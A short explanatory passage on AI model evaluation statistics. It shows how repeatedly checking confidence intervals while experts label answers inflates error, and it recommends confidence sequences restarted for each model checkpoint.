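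The same problem arises if experts label answers in batches and stop as soon as the interval excludes zero. In a simulation, Ameur and colleagues recalculated an ordinary 95% interval after every case, up to 3,000 cases, and all the intervals contained the true value in only 53.5% of runs. They recommend a confidence sequence, a series of wider intervals designed to all contain the true value, which did so in 99.5% of runs. Its guarantee applies to one frozen model on independently drawn tasks, so the developer has to start a new sequence for each checkpoint.
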